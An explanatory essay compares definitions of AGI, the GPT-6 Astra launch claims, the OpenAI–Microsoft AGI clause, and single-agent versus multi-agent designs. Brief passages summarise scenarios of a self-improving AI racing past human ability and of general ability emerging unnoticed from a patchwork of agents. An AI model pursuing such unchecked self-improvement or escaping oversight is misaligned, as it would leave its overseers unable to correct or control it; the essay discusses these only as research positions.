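Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. The definition is close to Chollet's, but it drops the word "general" and doesn't use human performance as the benchmark. They also argue that specialised systems will beat general ones, though the definition doesn't require this.

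Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a good definition must be feasible and consistent, and that there must be a way to assess progress towards it. They judge that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is inconsistent because it calls human ability general, that Legg and Hutter's is not feasible, and that progress towards OpenAI's can't be assessed because the list of tasks to test would never stop growing. Their table includes OpenAI's definition twice, once wrongly credited to Morris and colleagues, and they reject it for a different reason each time.

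SAI avoids some of these problems. It leaves out useless tasks, such as the lamp rules with no pattern, so the no free lunch theorem is no obstacle. Measuring how fast a system learns is also easier than testing every skill it might have.

But a system's learning speed depends on which tasks are measured and how they are weighted. Suppose one system takes an hour to learn to sort parcels and nine hours to learn to read X-rays, while another takes four hours for each. If the tasks count equally, the first averages five hours and the second averages four, so the second is faster. If sorting parcels counts three times as much, the first averages three hours and is faster. An evaluator of SAI therefore needs a list of tasks and a weight for each, and the list of useful tasks is as open-ended as the list of economically valuable ones. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined and say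 its exact meaning is largely separate from their argument, but the measurement depends on it. Raw speed also favours a system that has already practised something similar, which Chollet's formula corrects for by counting prior knowledge.

"Any task humans can do" is also a very wide scope. A system that could learn every human job, craft and game better than people do would be general in the usual sense of the word. SAI mostly changes the name and whether the system must already have the skills or only be able to acquire them.

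### What the g factor shows about people

Psychologists call human intelligence general for a different reason, which is that people's scores on tests as different as vocabulary and pattern puzzles are correlated, a correlation they call the g factor. In their review of the research, Legg and Hutter report that the standard tests all measure roughly the same thing, and that a person's result is stable over time and predicts academic success well.

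So g is evidence against the idea that mental abilities are separate from one another. If they were, someone's vocabulary score would not help predict their puzzle score.

Correlated test scores don't show that the brain has a single all-purpose problem solver, because many overlapping processes could produce the same correlations. The body has no single organ for athletics, but people who sprint well probably tend to jump well too, because strength, coordination and training contribute to both.

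The g factor also doesn't show that human abilities cover a large share of possible tasks. As with the language models that Krakauer analysed, a common factor can't reveal a gap that the whole group shares, such as being unable to follow a rule for a thousand switches. The correlations also come from tests that people wrote for people. LeCun could accept every finding about g and still say that humans are specialised.

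Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists, whether natural or artificial. She sees the mind as a set of abilities that can work against one another. One of her main examples is the trade-off between exploring new possibilities and exploiting what one already knows. A four-year-old will try out an odd explanation that an adult would dismiss, but the adult is far better at using what they know to get everyone dressed and out of the house on time.

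Her view is compatible with the correlations, because adults who are good at one kind of test can also tend to be good at another even if each mind has to give up some exploration to get better at carrying out plans. But if abilities do conflict, a single number for intelligence doesn't show the conflict, and no mind could be the best at everything. That is a serious problem for the idea that general intelligence is one quantity a machine could have more of, but less of a problem if the term just means that people can learn many different things.

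### General relative to what

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, formalizes the dependence on tasks and weights. If AGI means solving every problem, it is impossible, because some problems, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop, have no general solution on any computer. If AGI means solving every problem within a limited set, the definition depends mostly on which set is chosen. Majumdar concludes that the claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, until someone specifies the set of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to measure performance, and what resources the system may use.

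He also argues that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and a system succeeds on 90.5% of tasks. If 1% of the weight moves from tasks it passes to tasks it fails, its score drops to 89.5% and it is no longer AGI. But on an ordinary average, moving 1% of the weight changes the score by at most one percentage point, so the verdict can change only for systems near the pass mark. The score is more stable than the verdict, which is a good reason to report the score.

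Resources are the part people most often leave out. Legg and Hutter leave them out on purpose, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would think it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. That is a fair point about what the word "intelligence" means, but a claim about what a system can do needs a limit on time and memory. For example, most adults could multiply two 20-digit numbers with a pencil and an hour, but hardly anyone could do it mentally in a second. Majumdar's list of resources covers computing power, memory, time, the number of examples and the use of outside tools.

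Whether humans are general depends on the same choices. Humans are very general if the tasks are the ones people have found worth learning, and a learner has teachers, books and several years for each. But if the tasks are all the possible rules for a thousand switches, with equal weight on each and one lifetime to learn them, both humans and machines are hardly general at all.

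## Why people reach different verdicts on the same system

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day see the model as the arrival of AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. According to Fortune (2026), he credited 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting an earlier post that said 300,000.

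Brockman's claim was vaguer than the headlines. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), he says the AGI era has begun "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI.

Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that year that AGI existed. By AGI he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as saying that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building another Nvidia. Shortly before Astra came out, he said on an earnings call that AGI milestones were "kind of senseless at this point", according to TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough*.

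### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

The AGI Society, the organisation behind the AGI conferences, noticed that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. On 10 September it published a table that sets Astra's results beside the tests researchers have proposed. The Society found evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence, including reasoning, software engineering and computer use, but nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others. The table lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain by its design.

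The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with another system's work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped formalise and check it.

The table also includes a test by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. They chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. According to Business Today, Marcus says Astra manages one or two, but this is his own count, and he has a bet that depends on the list.

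The consultancy Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. If so, Marcus can't use the test to show that a system isn't general. A system that passes eight very hard tasks is probably general, but one that fails them may also be general and not yet good enough to pass.

Verdicts also depend on which tests people look at. OpenAI reports that Astra does 10% to 20% better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on specialised tests. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both models the same overall score, 61, and found Astra worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, is confident that people will find trivial things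 an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He says in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

### The argument that AGI already exists

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks had made a more careful case in Nature in February 2026, seven months before Astra. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of it. The argument has four steps:

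1. A system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.
2. There is no exact threshold, but there are clear cases. Humans have general intelligence, and pocket calculators don't.
3. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, so they should judge machines in the same way.
4. By that standard the best language models qualify, because people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

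Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and his colleagues use. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert work, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his colleagues say the best models have reached the first two levels, and they don't require the third because few humans reach it.

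Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had made a similar claim in October 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but it could follow loops and conditional instructions, which made it general-purpose in a way that earlier machines weren't. Later computers were faster and had more memory, but ENIAC already had this key property.

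The comparison between general intelligence and general-purpose computers is weaker than it looks, because computer science has an exact account of what makes a computer general-purpose and no equivalent account exists for intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, doubts that Alan Turing would have applied his idea of a universal machine to intelligence. GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, also could not process images or sound in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, and making it faster would not have given it either ability.

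### Whether behaviour is enough

The most basic objection is to step 3. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues on Daily Nous that a large enough table of ready-made answers could respond sensibly to anything a person typed, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He compares judging intelligence to shopping for fruit, where a quick look normally shows that an apple is real, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, people know how humans come to give good answers, so a good answer from a human is better evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a machine.

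Maudlin is right that this background knowledge matters. But nobody could build a table that covers every conversation, and a smaller one would fail on unfamiliar questions. Success at problems that nobody prepared for is therefore good evidence of intelligence, even in a machine. Maudlin would still deny that it settles the matter, because he thinks intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers.

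Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus support a similar view in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* with a 2025 study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, so a test that compared only the ratings would have missed a difference in how they handled uncertainty. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the material explicitly mentioned the uncertainty.

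The study covers older models, but the weakness hasn't disappeared. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra, down from 92% for Sol. Chen and his colleagues reply that humans also confidently assert false memories. One reader of Daily Nous answers that a philosophy professor can at least say roughly where their knowledge ends.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen's side of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible ability in new situations, and that economic definitions came later. This fairly describes what Goertzel's community wanted, but Gubrud's 1997 definition already required systems that could replace people in industry and war. They also cite Legg and Hutter's definition, but it measures only what an agent achieves, so it doesn't support an argument against judging systems by their behaviour.

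Another objection is that Chen and his colleagues are inconsistent. They define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but they call it a bias towards humans when critics say that many of those tasks need a body. They point out that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Daniel Story replies on Daily Nous that the alien might well be intelligent and still fail their definition, because it can't do what humans do with their bodies. Chen and his colleagues could fix this by leaving out physical tasks, but their claim would then be narrower.

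The *Nature* article also concedes that language models don't set their own goals, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. This comparison supports calling the models intelligent in the everyday sense, but not calling them AGI under OpenAI's definition, which requires "highly autonomous" systems. A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), criticises the article for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Because of that shift, a reader who accepts that a system is intelligent may also assume it meets a company's definition of AGI.

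Critics say children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and his colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level is just as good as one who took one year. The two do play equally well, but Chollet would still call the faster learner more intelligent, and more evidence about how well either plays would not change his mind.

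### Doing or learning, and which tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions by two questions. Does the system have to do the tasks already, or only be able to learn them? And which tasks count? They allow four answers to the second question, which gives eight combinations. The definitions fit roughly like this:

| Which tasks | Can do them already | Can learn to do them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter | Hassabis, in his reply to LeCun |
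| Anything important | | Goldfeder and colleagues |
| Anything humans can do | Hendrycks and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | Chollet |
| Anything important that humans can do | Nilsson; OpenAI's Charter | |

The bottom right cell is empty, but it would suit an employer who wanted a machine that could learn any job as quickly as a new recruit.

Some definitions are hard to classify as being about ability or adaptability. Legg and Hutter's agent doesn't know the rules of its environment in advance, so it has to learn in order to score well, although Goldfeder and colleagues say Legg and Hutter emphasise ability over adaptability. Nilsson's test was whether machines could do jobs, but he wanted people to build teachable machines.

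The map also leaves out how well a system has to perform. Chen et al. and Hendrycks et al. share a cell but reach opposite conclusions, largely because Chen et al. require a system to do almost all human tasks, while Hendrycks et al. require full marks in every area. Goldfeder et al. consider a third question, whether the system has any inner experience, but set it aside because nobody has a test for it. The map also omits Maudlin's objection, which concerns how the system produces its answers.

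### A chess engine, a child, a model and a company

Applying the definitions to four cases shows how much they differ. For this exercise, "artificial" doesn't matter.

| Definition | Chess engine | Ten-year-old child | Best models of late 2026 | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks: equals a well-educated adult in ten abilities | No | No | No official score | Yes |
| Chollet: learns what humans can, as efficiently | No | Yes | Close in puzzle games, unknown elsewhere | Yes, if hiring doesn't count as learning |
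| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms humans at most valuable work | No | No | Not yet | Only if it can hire anyone it needs |
| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in all computable environments | Very low score | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Goldfeder: can learn to beat humans at any human task, and do useful tasks humans can't | No | No | Not shown | Doubtful |
| Chen: does almost all human cognitive tasks | No | Yes, judging by conversation | Yes | Yes |

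The chess engine is the only easy case. Nobody's definition makes it general.

Most people would say a ten-year-old has general intelligence, but a ten-year-old fails the first and third definitions because they can't do calculus or most jobs. Those definitions require an adult's level of skill as well as a wide range, which is reasonable for a machine meant to replace adults but odd as an account of the word "general". The definition from Chen and his colleagues has a milder version of this problem. Read literally, it also excludes the child, who can't yet do much of what adults can. The child passes only because Chen and his colleagues accept ordinary conversation as a first level of evidence.

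Chollet's standard and Chen's levels also lead to opposite answers about whether the child or the model is more general. The child is clearly general by Chollet's standard, while the model still has to demonstrate generality outside the puzzle games. The model ranks higher on Chen's levels because it has done expert work and the child has only held a conversation.

Under the Charter, the verdict on Astra depends on whether it is autonomous and whether it outperforms people at most valuable work. It has made progress on autonomy. Business Standard reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for Sol, and scored about seven points higher. Astra is further from outperforming people at most valuable work, since even the best system still fails most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

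A large company passes more of these definitions than anything else in the table, because it can assign each task to the employee who is best at it. Chollet's definition is hard to apply to a company, which can buy a skill instead of learning it. A car maker that hires a dentist, for example, can offer dentistry the next day. Huang's remark about Nvidia suggests that he, too, considers a company a much higher standard than an agent with one successful app.

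### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Until April 2026, the choice of definition could also have had large financial consequences. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI under an agreement that would not let Microsoft benefit from AGI, so the two companies needed a way to decide when AGI had arrived. Fletcher and Khan cite a report, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI could declare AGI only once its technology had generated $100 billion in profits.

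Fletcher and Khan ask what "generate" means in the profit threshold, and whether the AI itself would have to create the profit. The threshold also measures more than ability, since an oil company could pass it by selling oil. But accountants can check profits more easily than anyone can check whether a system can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Under revised terms announced in October 2025, OpenAI would go on sharing its revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025). If OpenAI had earned $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it (both figures are invented), each year of delay in the panel's verdict would have been worth $10 billion to Microsoft. Fletcher and Khan warn that such a threshold can reward both companies for postponing the verdict and for staying vague about what a system can do. But OpenAI would have had a strong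 reason to want an early verdict, which is presumably why neither company could decide alone.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, were unchanged. On 27 April they announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, with a cap on the total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the industry closely, concludes from the two statements that the AGI clause is dead. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads the new terms the same way. So when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, his announcement no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

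### Who gains from a yes or a no

Other incentives remained. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial reason to declare AGI, and Huang plainly did, since he was crediting his own company's chips. OpenAI was launching a product that cost two and a half times as much per token as its predecessor, and calling it a new era probably helped to sell it.

Such incentives can also affect which results a company publishes. OpenAI reported Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in its draft for journalists and 99.9% on the launch page. Live Science reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, blame changes like this on rerunning tests under different settings to find the highest score. Both figures come from ARC Prize's own runs at different reasoning settings, so OpenAI ended up advertising the best of several real scores.

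Not everyone has an incentive to say AGI has arrived, and those who do can include an AI company's critics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, claimed in court filings that GPT-4 and its variants were already a form of AGI, according to Fletcher and Khan.

Critics have reputations to protect as well. Marcus has spent more than two decades arguing that promises of imminent success are wrong, and in an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society he called the investment in AI a trillion-dollar bet. Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts, because he helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but answered Huang with the ten tasks instead. The complaint has some merit, but using that definition might not change his answer, since it requires full marks in every area.

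This makes it more important that Huang and Marcus say in advance what would count as success, though it doesn't show that either is wrong.

### Agreeing on a definition first

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes that before judging whether a system is AGI, people grade the definition on five criteria and then ask who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may change it. A definition from a company that benefits from the verdict is less suitable as a public standard, like a safety rule written by the firm that has to follow it, though it may still be correct.

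The paper tests a sample claim against different definitions of AGI. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper finds that evidence from 2024 and 2025 supports this under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on human psychology, learning efficiency or DeepMind's levels. Under economic definitions, the claim can't be judged without evidence that AI is replacing labour. The claim sounds strong partly because it combines a demanding comparison (a well-educated adult) with an easy requirement ("many" tasks).

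The paper's one author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so nobody knows yet whether other people would get the same results. The procedure also can't make anyone agree. The paper compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, terms such as "art" that both describe and praise, so people who know all the facts still disagree about them.

Defining AGI in advance doesn't ensure that people will accept the definition or use it. Forrester says it wrote down its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra, and now concludes that AGI has arrived but is only barely competent. The early date protects Forrester from the charge of adjusting its criteria to fit Astra, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept them. OpenAI has had a written definition since 2018, but Brockman didn't apply it. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at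 the University of Sydney, tells Information Age that OpenAI's definition contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward.

### Dropping the term

Some researchers would rather stop using AGI as a goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people who want very different things can all say they are working towards AGI. They say it also makes choices about values look technical. They propose that researchers pursue several specific goals instead, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

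A vague goal can still guide research. Medicine has no exact definition of health, but doctors know that a vaccine is progress. The goal of AGI has already guided research to some extent, by bringing researchers with very different methods to Goertzel's conferences.

Goldfeder and colleagues consider this answer but reject it because they think a mistaken idea of generality hides how people could build such a system and narrows the goal to imitating humans. Their worry about imitation is reasonable, since a field that aims only to match people may neglect useful tasks that people can't do. But that objection applies to only one particular definition. It doesn't show that a goal has to be exact, and their own replacement isn't exact either.

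Vague definitions of AGI cause more trouble for courts, regulators and business partners, who need a threshold to decide whether it has been reached, than for researchers choosing what to work on next. OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have come to the same conclusion about their payments, which now depend on a date and a maximum amount.

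## One system or many working together

A large company can do the work of many professions, but it uses thousands of people to do it, and most of them don't know what the others know. Few definitions of AGI depend on whether such a company is one system, but the central-system claim does, because its first premise is that a single system is aware of the context. The claim therefore needs a test for whether the orchard farmer's weather service, legal database and language model count as one system.

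### Four tests of being one

There are four obvious tests of whether something is one system or many: whether its parts share parameters, share a memory, or pursue the same goal, and whether a single part makes the decisions.

Shared parameters are easy to check, but they are weak evidence that several AI processes form one system. When two strangers talk to the same language model at the same moment, the same parameters produce both sets of answers, but if one stranger mentions a beehive, the other's answers can't take it into account. A shared goal is even weaker evidence, since two charities can both want to end malaria without knowing about each other.

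Shared memory is a more promising test of whether several parts form one system, but rival law firms can use the same public library and remain rivals. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, look instead at where decisions are made. They define an agent as a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. They count a system as a single agent if all its perceiving, planning and acting happen in one such loop, even if the model uses tools or checks its own work. By this test, the farmer has one system if the language model consults the other two services and then decides. But the model can't bring their knowledge together unless it receives the relevant facts.

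For the central-system claim, memory and decision therefore matter together. A fact stored anywhere in the system has to be able to reach whatever makes the decision. The four tests give different results for different systems:

| | Same parameters | Shared memory | Same goal | One point of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | No, each region has its own connections | Mostly | Often not | Usually one action at a time, but no known seat |
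| Mixture-of-experts model | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model with its harness | One model, plus tools that have none of its parameters | Yes, if the harness keeps records | Yes | Yes |
| Group of copies of one model | Yes | Only what they share | If someone gives them one | Depends on the set-up |

The brain is the usual model of a unified system, but Goldfeder and colleagues describe it as a system of systems. Its unity depends on the connections between its parts. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, when an object was flashed on the left side of their view, some patients said they had seen nothing but could pick it out with their left hand. The information was in the brain but couldn't reach the part that controls speech.

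Copies of one model are in a similar position. They have identical parameters, but each has its own context window and gets information from the others' only when they share it. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that agents' representations of their surroundings overlap by only 34% after ten interactions. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies how well the behaviour Anthropic trained into a single agent carries over to teams of agents that share a goal and run on the same Anthropic model. This needs studying because shared parameters and a shared goal may not be enough to make a group behave like one agent.

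### How a mixture-of-experts model works

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. This makes it possible to have a very large number of parameters without using them all for every token. In each of these layers, the process works like this:

1. The token arrives as a list of numbers that reflects both the token itself and the text around it.
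2. A router, which is a small set of parameters, uses this list to give every expert a score. Suppose experts A, B, C and D score 2, 1, 0 and −1.
3. The layer keeps the highest scorers, here A and B, and converts their scores into weights that add up to 1. With the usual formula, A gets 0.73 and B gets 0.27.
4. Only A and B process the token.
5. The layer adds 0.73 times A's output to 0.27 times B's and passes the result on. The next such layer has its own router and experts, and chooses again.

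The name "expert" is misleading, because nobody assigns one subnetwork to chemistry and another to law. Training adjusts the routers and experts together, and the experts need not divide the work by subject. The company Mistral AI looked for subject specialists in its Mixtral model and found no obvious pattern.

Between the expert layers, every token passes through shared layers where it can draw on information from earlier tokens. One expert's output for a word about bees can therefore influence how another expert processes a later word about contracts. The model is one system by the test of memory and decision, even though parts of it are divided into experts.

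*Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three differences between a mixture-of-experts model and a team of agents. Agents can reason over many steps, while experts work within a single pass through the network. Agents can also pass work along chains and branches, instead of having a router send it straight to an expert. Finally, training shapes the model's router and experts together, while a team's dispatcher can also use outside tools and revise its choices as it goes.

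### The case for many

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky argued that a single mind consists of many parts, none of them intelligent on its own. When a child builds a tower of blocks, Minsky attributes the work to a process called Builder, which relies on Begin, Add and End. Add in turn relies on Find, Get and Put. The parts can also conflict, as when hunger competes with play. If Minsky is right, a system can have many parts and still be one mind, though the parts he describes have the advantage of sharing one body.

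Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model (2019) applies a similar idea to whole industries. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the view that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinated services, each limited to its own task, than from a single agent. One of Drexler's services develops new services, so unlike the switchboard with a thousand programs, such a system could build a new program for a new game.

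Tomašev and colleagues propose that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents that individually fall short of it. In their example, a group of agents can do financial analysis although none of its members can. Agent A takes a request for a financial report and has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the figures, agent D writes code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results.

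The patchwork might not need an agent A. Agents could find one another through directories and buy the skills they lack, and general ability could then emerge without anyone planning it or noticing right away. Tomašev and colleagues call AGI in this form a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large groups of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence.

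The economic argument for a patchwork is that the strongest model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper specialists. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $4 with a general model today would cost 25 cents in two years. A specialist at a quarter of that price would save 19 cents, which may not cover the trouble of finding it. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to stay slightly cheaper, which would still matter to a business with millions of such jobs.

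### When learning one task harms another

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue for specialists because training a model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them, an effect researchers call negative transfer. It happens when the tasks have to share limited network capacity or when training on them changes the same parameters in opposite directions. Suppose a network has one adjustable number, which works best at 2 for translation and at 10 for chemistry, and the error is the square of the distance from the best value. Training equally on both tasks sets the number to 6, so each task has an error of 16 instead of the 0 it would have with its own network.

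Liao and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call the "average trap". They assume that each task has one best setting of the parameters in its neighbourhood, and that the best settings for different tasks don't coincide. In large networks, though, many different settings usually do a task about equally well, so one of them may suit both tasks. Even in the toy example, a second adjustable number would let the network keep both 2 and 10 and use whichever the task required. Negative transfer does harm a network with too little capacity, but it doesn't prove that a larger one must compromise between tasks.

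Their second argument is that specialists need less data. If the inputs to a problem can vary in D independent ways, a learner that knows nothing else about the problem needs about 2^D times as many examples to halve its error. That is about a million times as many when D is 20, but only 16 times as many for a specialist whose inputs vary in four ways. However, this comparison assumes that each specialist starts with a simplified description of its own problem, while the generalist has to search the whole space without one. A large network may be able to discover the same simplifications during training.

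Liao and colleagues also conclude that there is a best number of specialists, since a router makes more mistakes when it has more of them to choose from. They say the other part of their error formula falls as specialists are added, but as written it rises. Their conclusion also depends on assuming that splitting the work makes each piece simpler to learn.

The best evidence for specialising comes from working systems such as AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins and which greatly improved on earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system also expected to fold laundry would match it, unless that system developed specialised parts of its own. They think developers concede the need for such parts when they build mixture-of-experts models. That is a fair reading, but it also means one system can get the benefits of specialising without being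 split into many.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated an earlier form of this question in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve its own design, with each improvement helping it make the next, until it went from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours. That would leave nobody else time to catch up. Hanson expected progress to come from many smaller improvements across an economy of firms that buy parts and ideas from one another, so a project that kept to itself would fall behind those that traded. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs with different designs could easily exchange what they had learned.

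Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing mainly about who would be in control, which is a separate question from how a system is built. One company could pull ahead of the world with a patchwork of a thousand programs, or rival companies could each run a single general model. The industry today looks more like the second case, so Hanson seems right so far that several firms would keep competing. Yudkowsky seems partly right that trade would be difficult, because companies don't buy the chemistry part of a rival's model and install it in their own, although they can train one model on another's answers.

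### The case for one

Tasks that look unrelated often have a lot in common. A medical model, a legal model and a chemistry model all have to read English. Suppose learning to read takes 90 units of training and each subject takes another 10. One model could learn fifty subjects with 590 units, while fifty specialists trained separately would need 5,000. Developers usually avoid this waste by adapting a general model to each subject, so the specialists depend on a generalist. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure.

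General models have also outperformed some specialists. In 2023 Microsoft researchers used only better prompts to get GPT-4 to beat Med-PaLM 2, a Google model tuned for medicine, on a standard set of nine medical benchmarks. The evidence is less clear outside language. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to beat the best specialised programs at chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

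AlphaZero illustrates how Goldfeder and colleagues answer the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods which use more computing power tend to beat methods based on human knowledge of a field. They agree with Sutton, and expect designers of future protein-folding systems to need to know less about proteins, but they still think such a system will benefit from doing nothing else.

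The most exact argument for a single system concerns what gets lost when one agent hands work to another. Suppose an agent reads the farmer's supermarket contract and reports "spraying allowed". It has left out the clause that bans one product, and an agent that sees only the report can't recover it. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a theorem from information theory to make this general. If C is the full context, M is a message based on it and Y is the right answer, then

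I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Whoever has C could write M themselves and then do whatever the reader of M would have done, so they can't be worse off.

This holds only if the single agent can make full use of C, and real models often can't. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text given to a small model, Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, a single agent did better than a chain of agents that each did one step, but at 70% the chain did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics hurt both, but the single agent stayed ahead. Some jobs are also too big for one context window. *Agensh* (2026) has up to 1,024 agents work on rebuilding programs with hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of source code.

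### One agent against several at equal compute

Several agents usually use more computing power than one, so a simple comparison can't show whether working together helped. Kim and colleagues gave each side the same maximum number of reasoning rounds in total and tested four kinds of team on six benchmarks. These are the average success rates on four of them:

| Task | One agent | Best kind of team |
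|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis divides well, much as in the example from Tomašev and colleagues, because separate agents can look into regulation, news and company accounts at the same time. Crafting an object in Minecraft is a task that doesn't divide well. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

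Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time, though the office tasks are an exception. They also report that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator. Those figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent did.

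Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with teams of agents given the same number of tokens for reasoning. The questions required linking several facts, for example to find the birthplace of the founder of a company that made a certain film. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and five kinds of team averaged between 33.3% and 38.8%. With only 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, debating agents scored 37.0% and the single agent scored 29.0%. With 10,000, the single agent's lead over the best team shrank to 0.3 points. A single agent can therefore reach about the same result on these questions with less computation.

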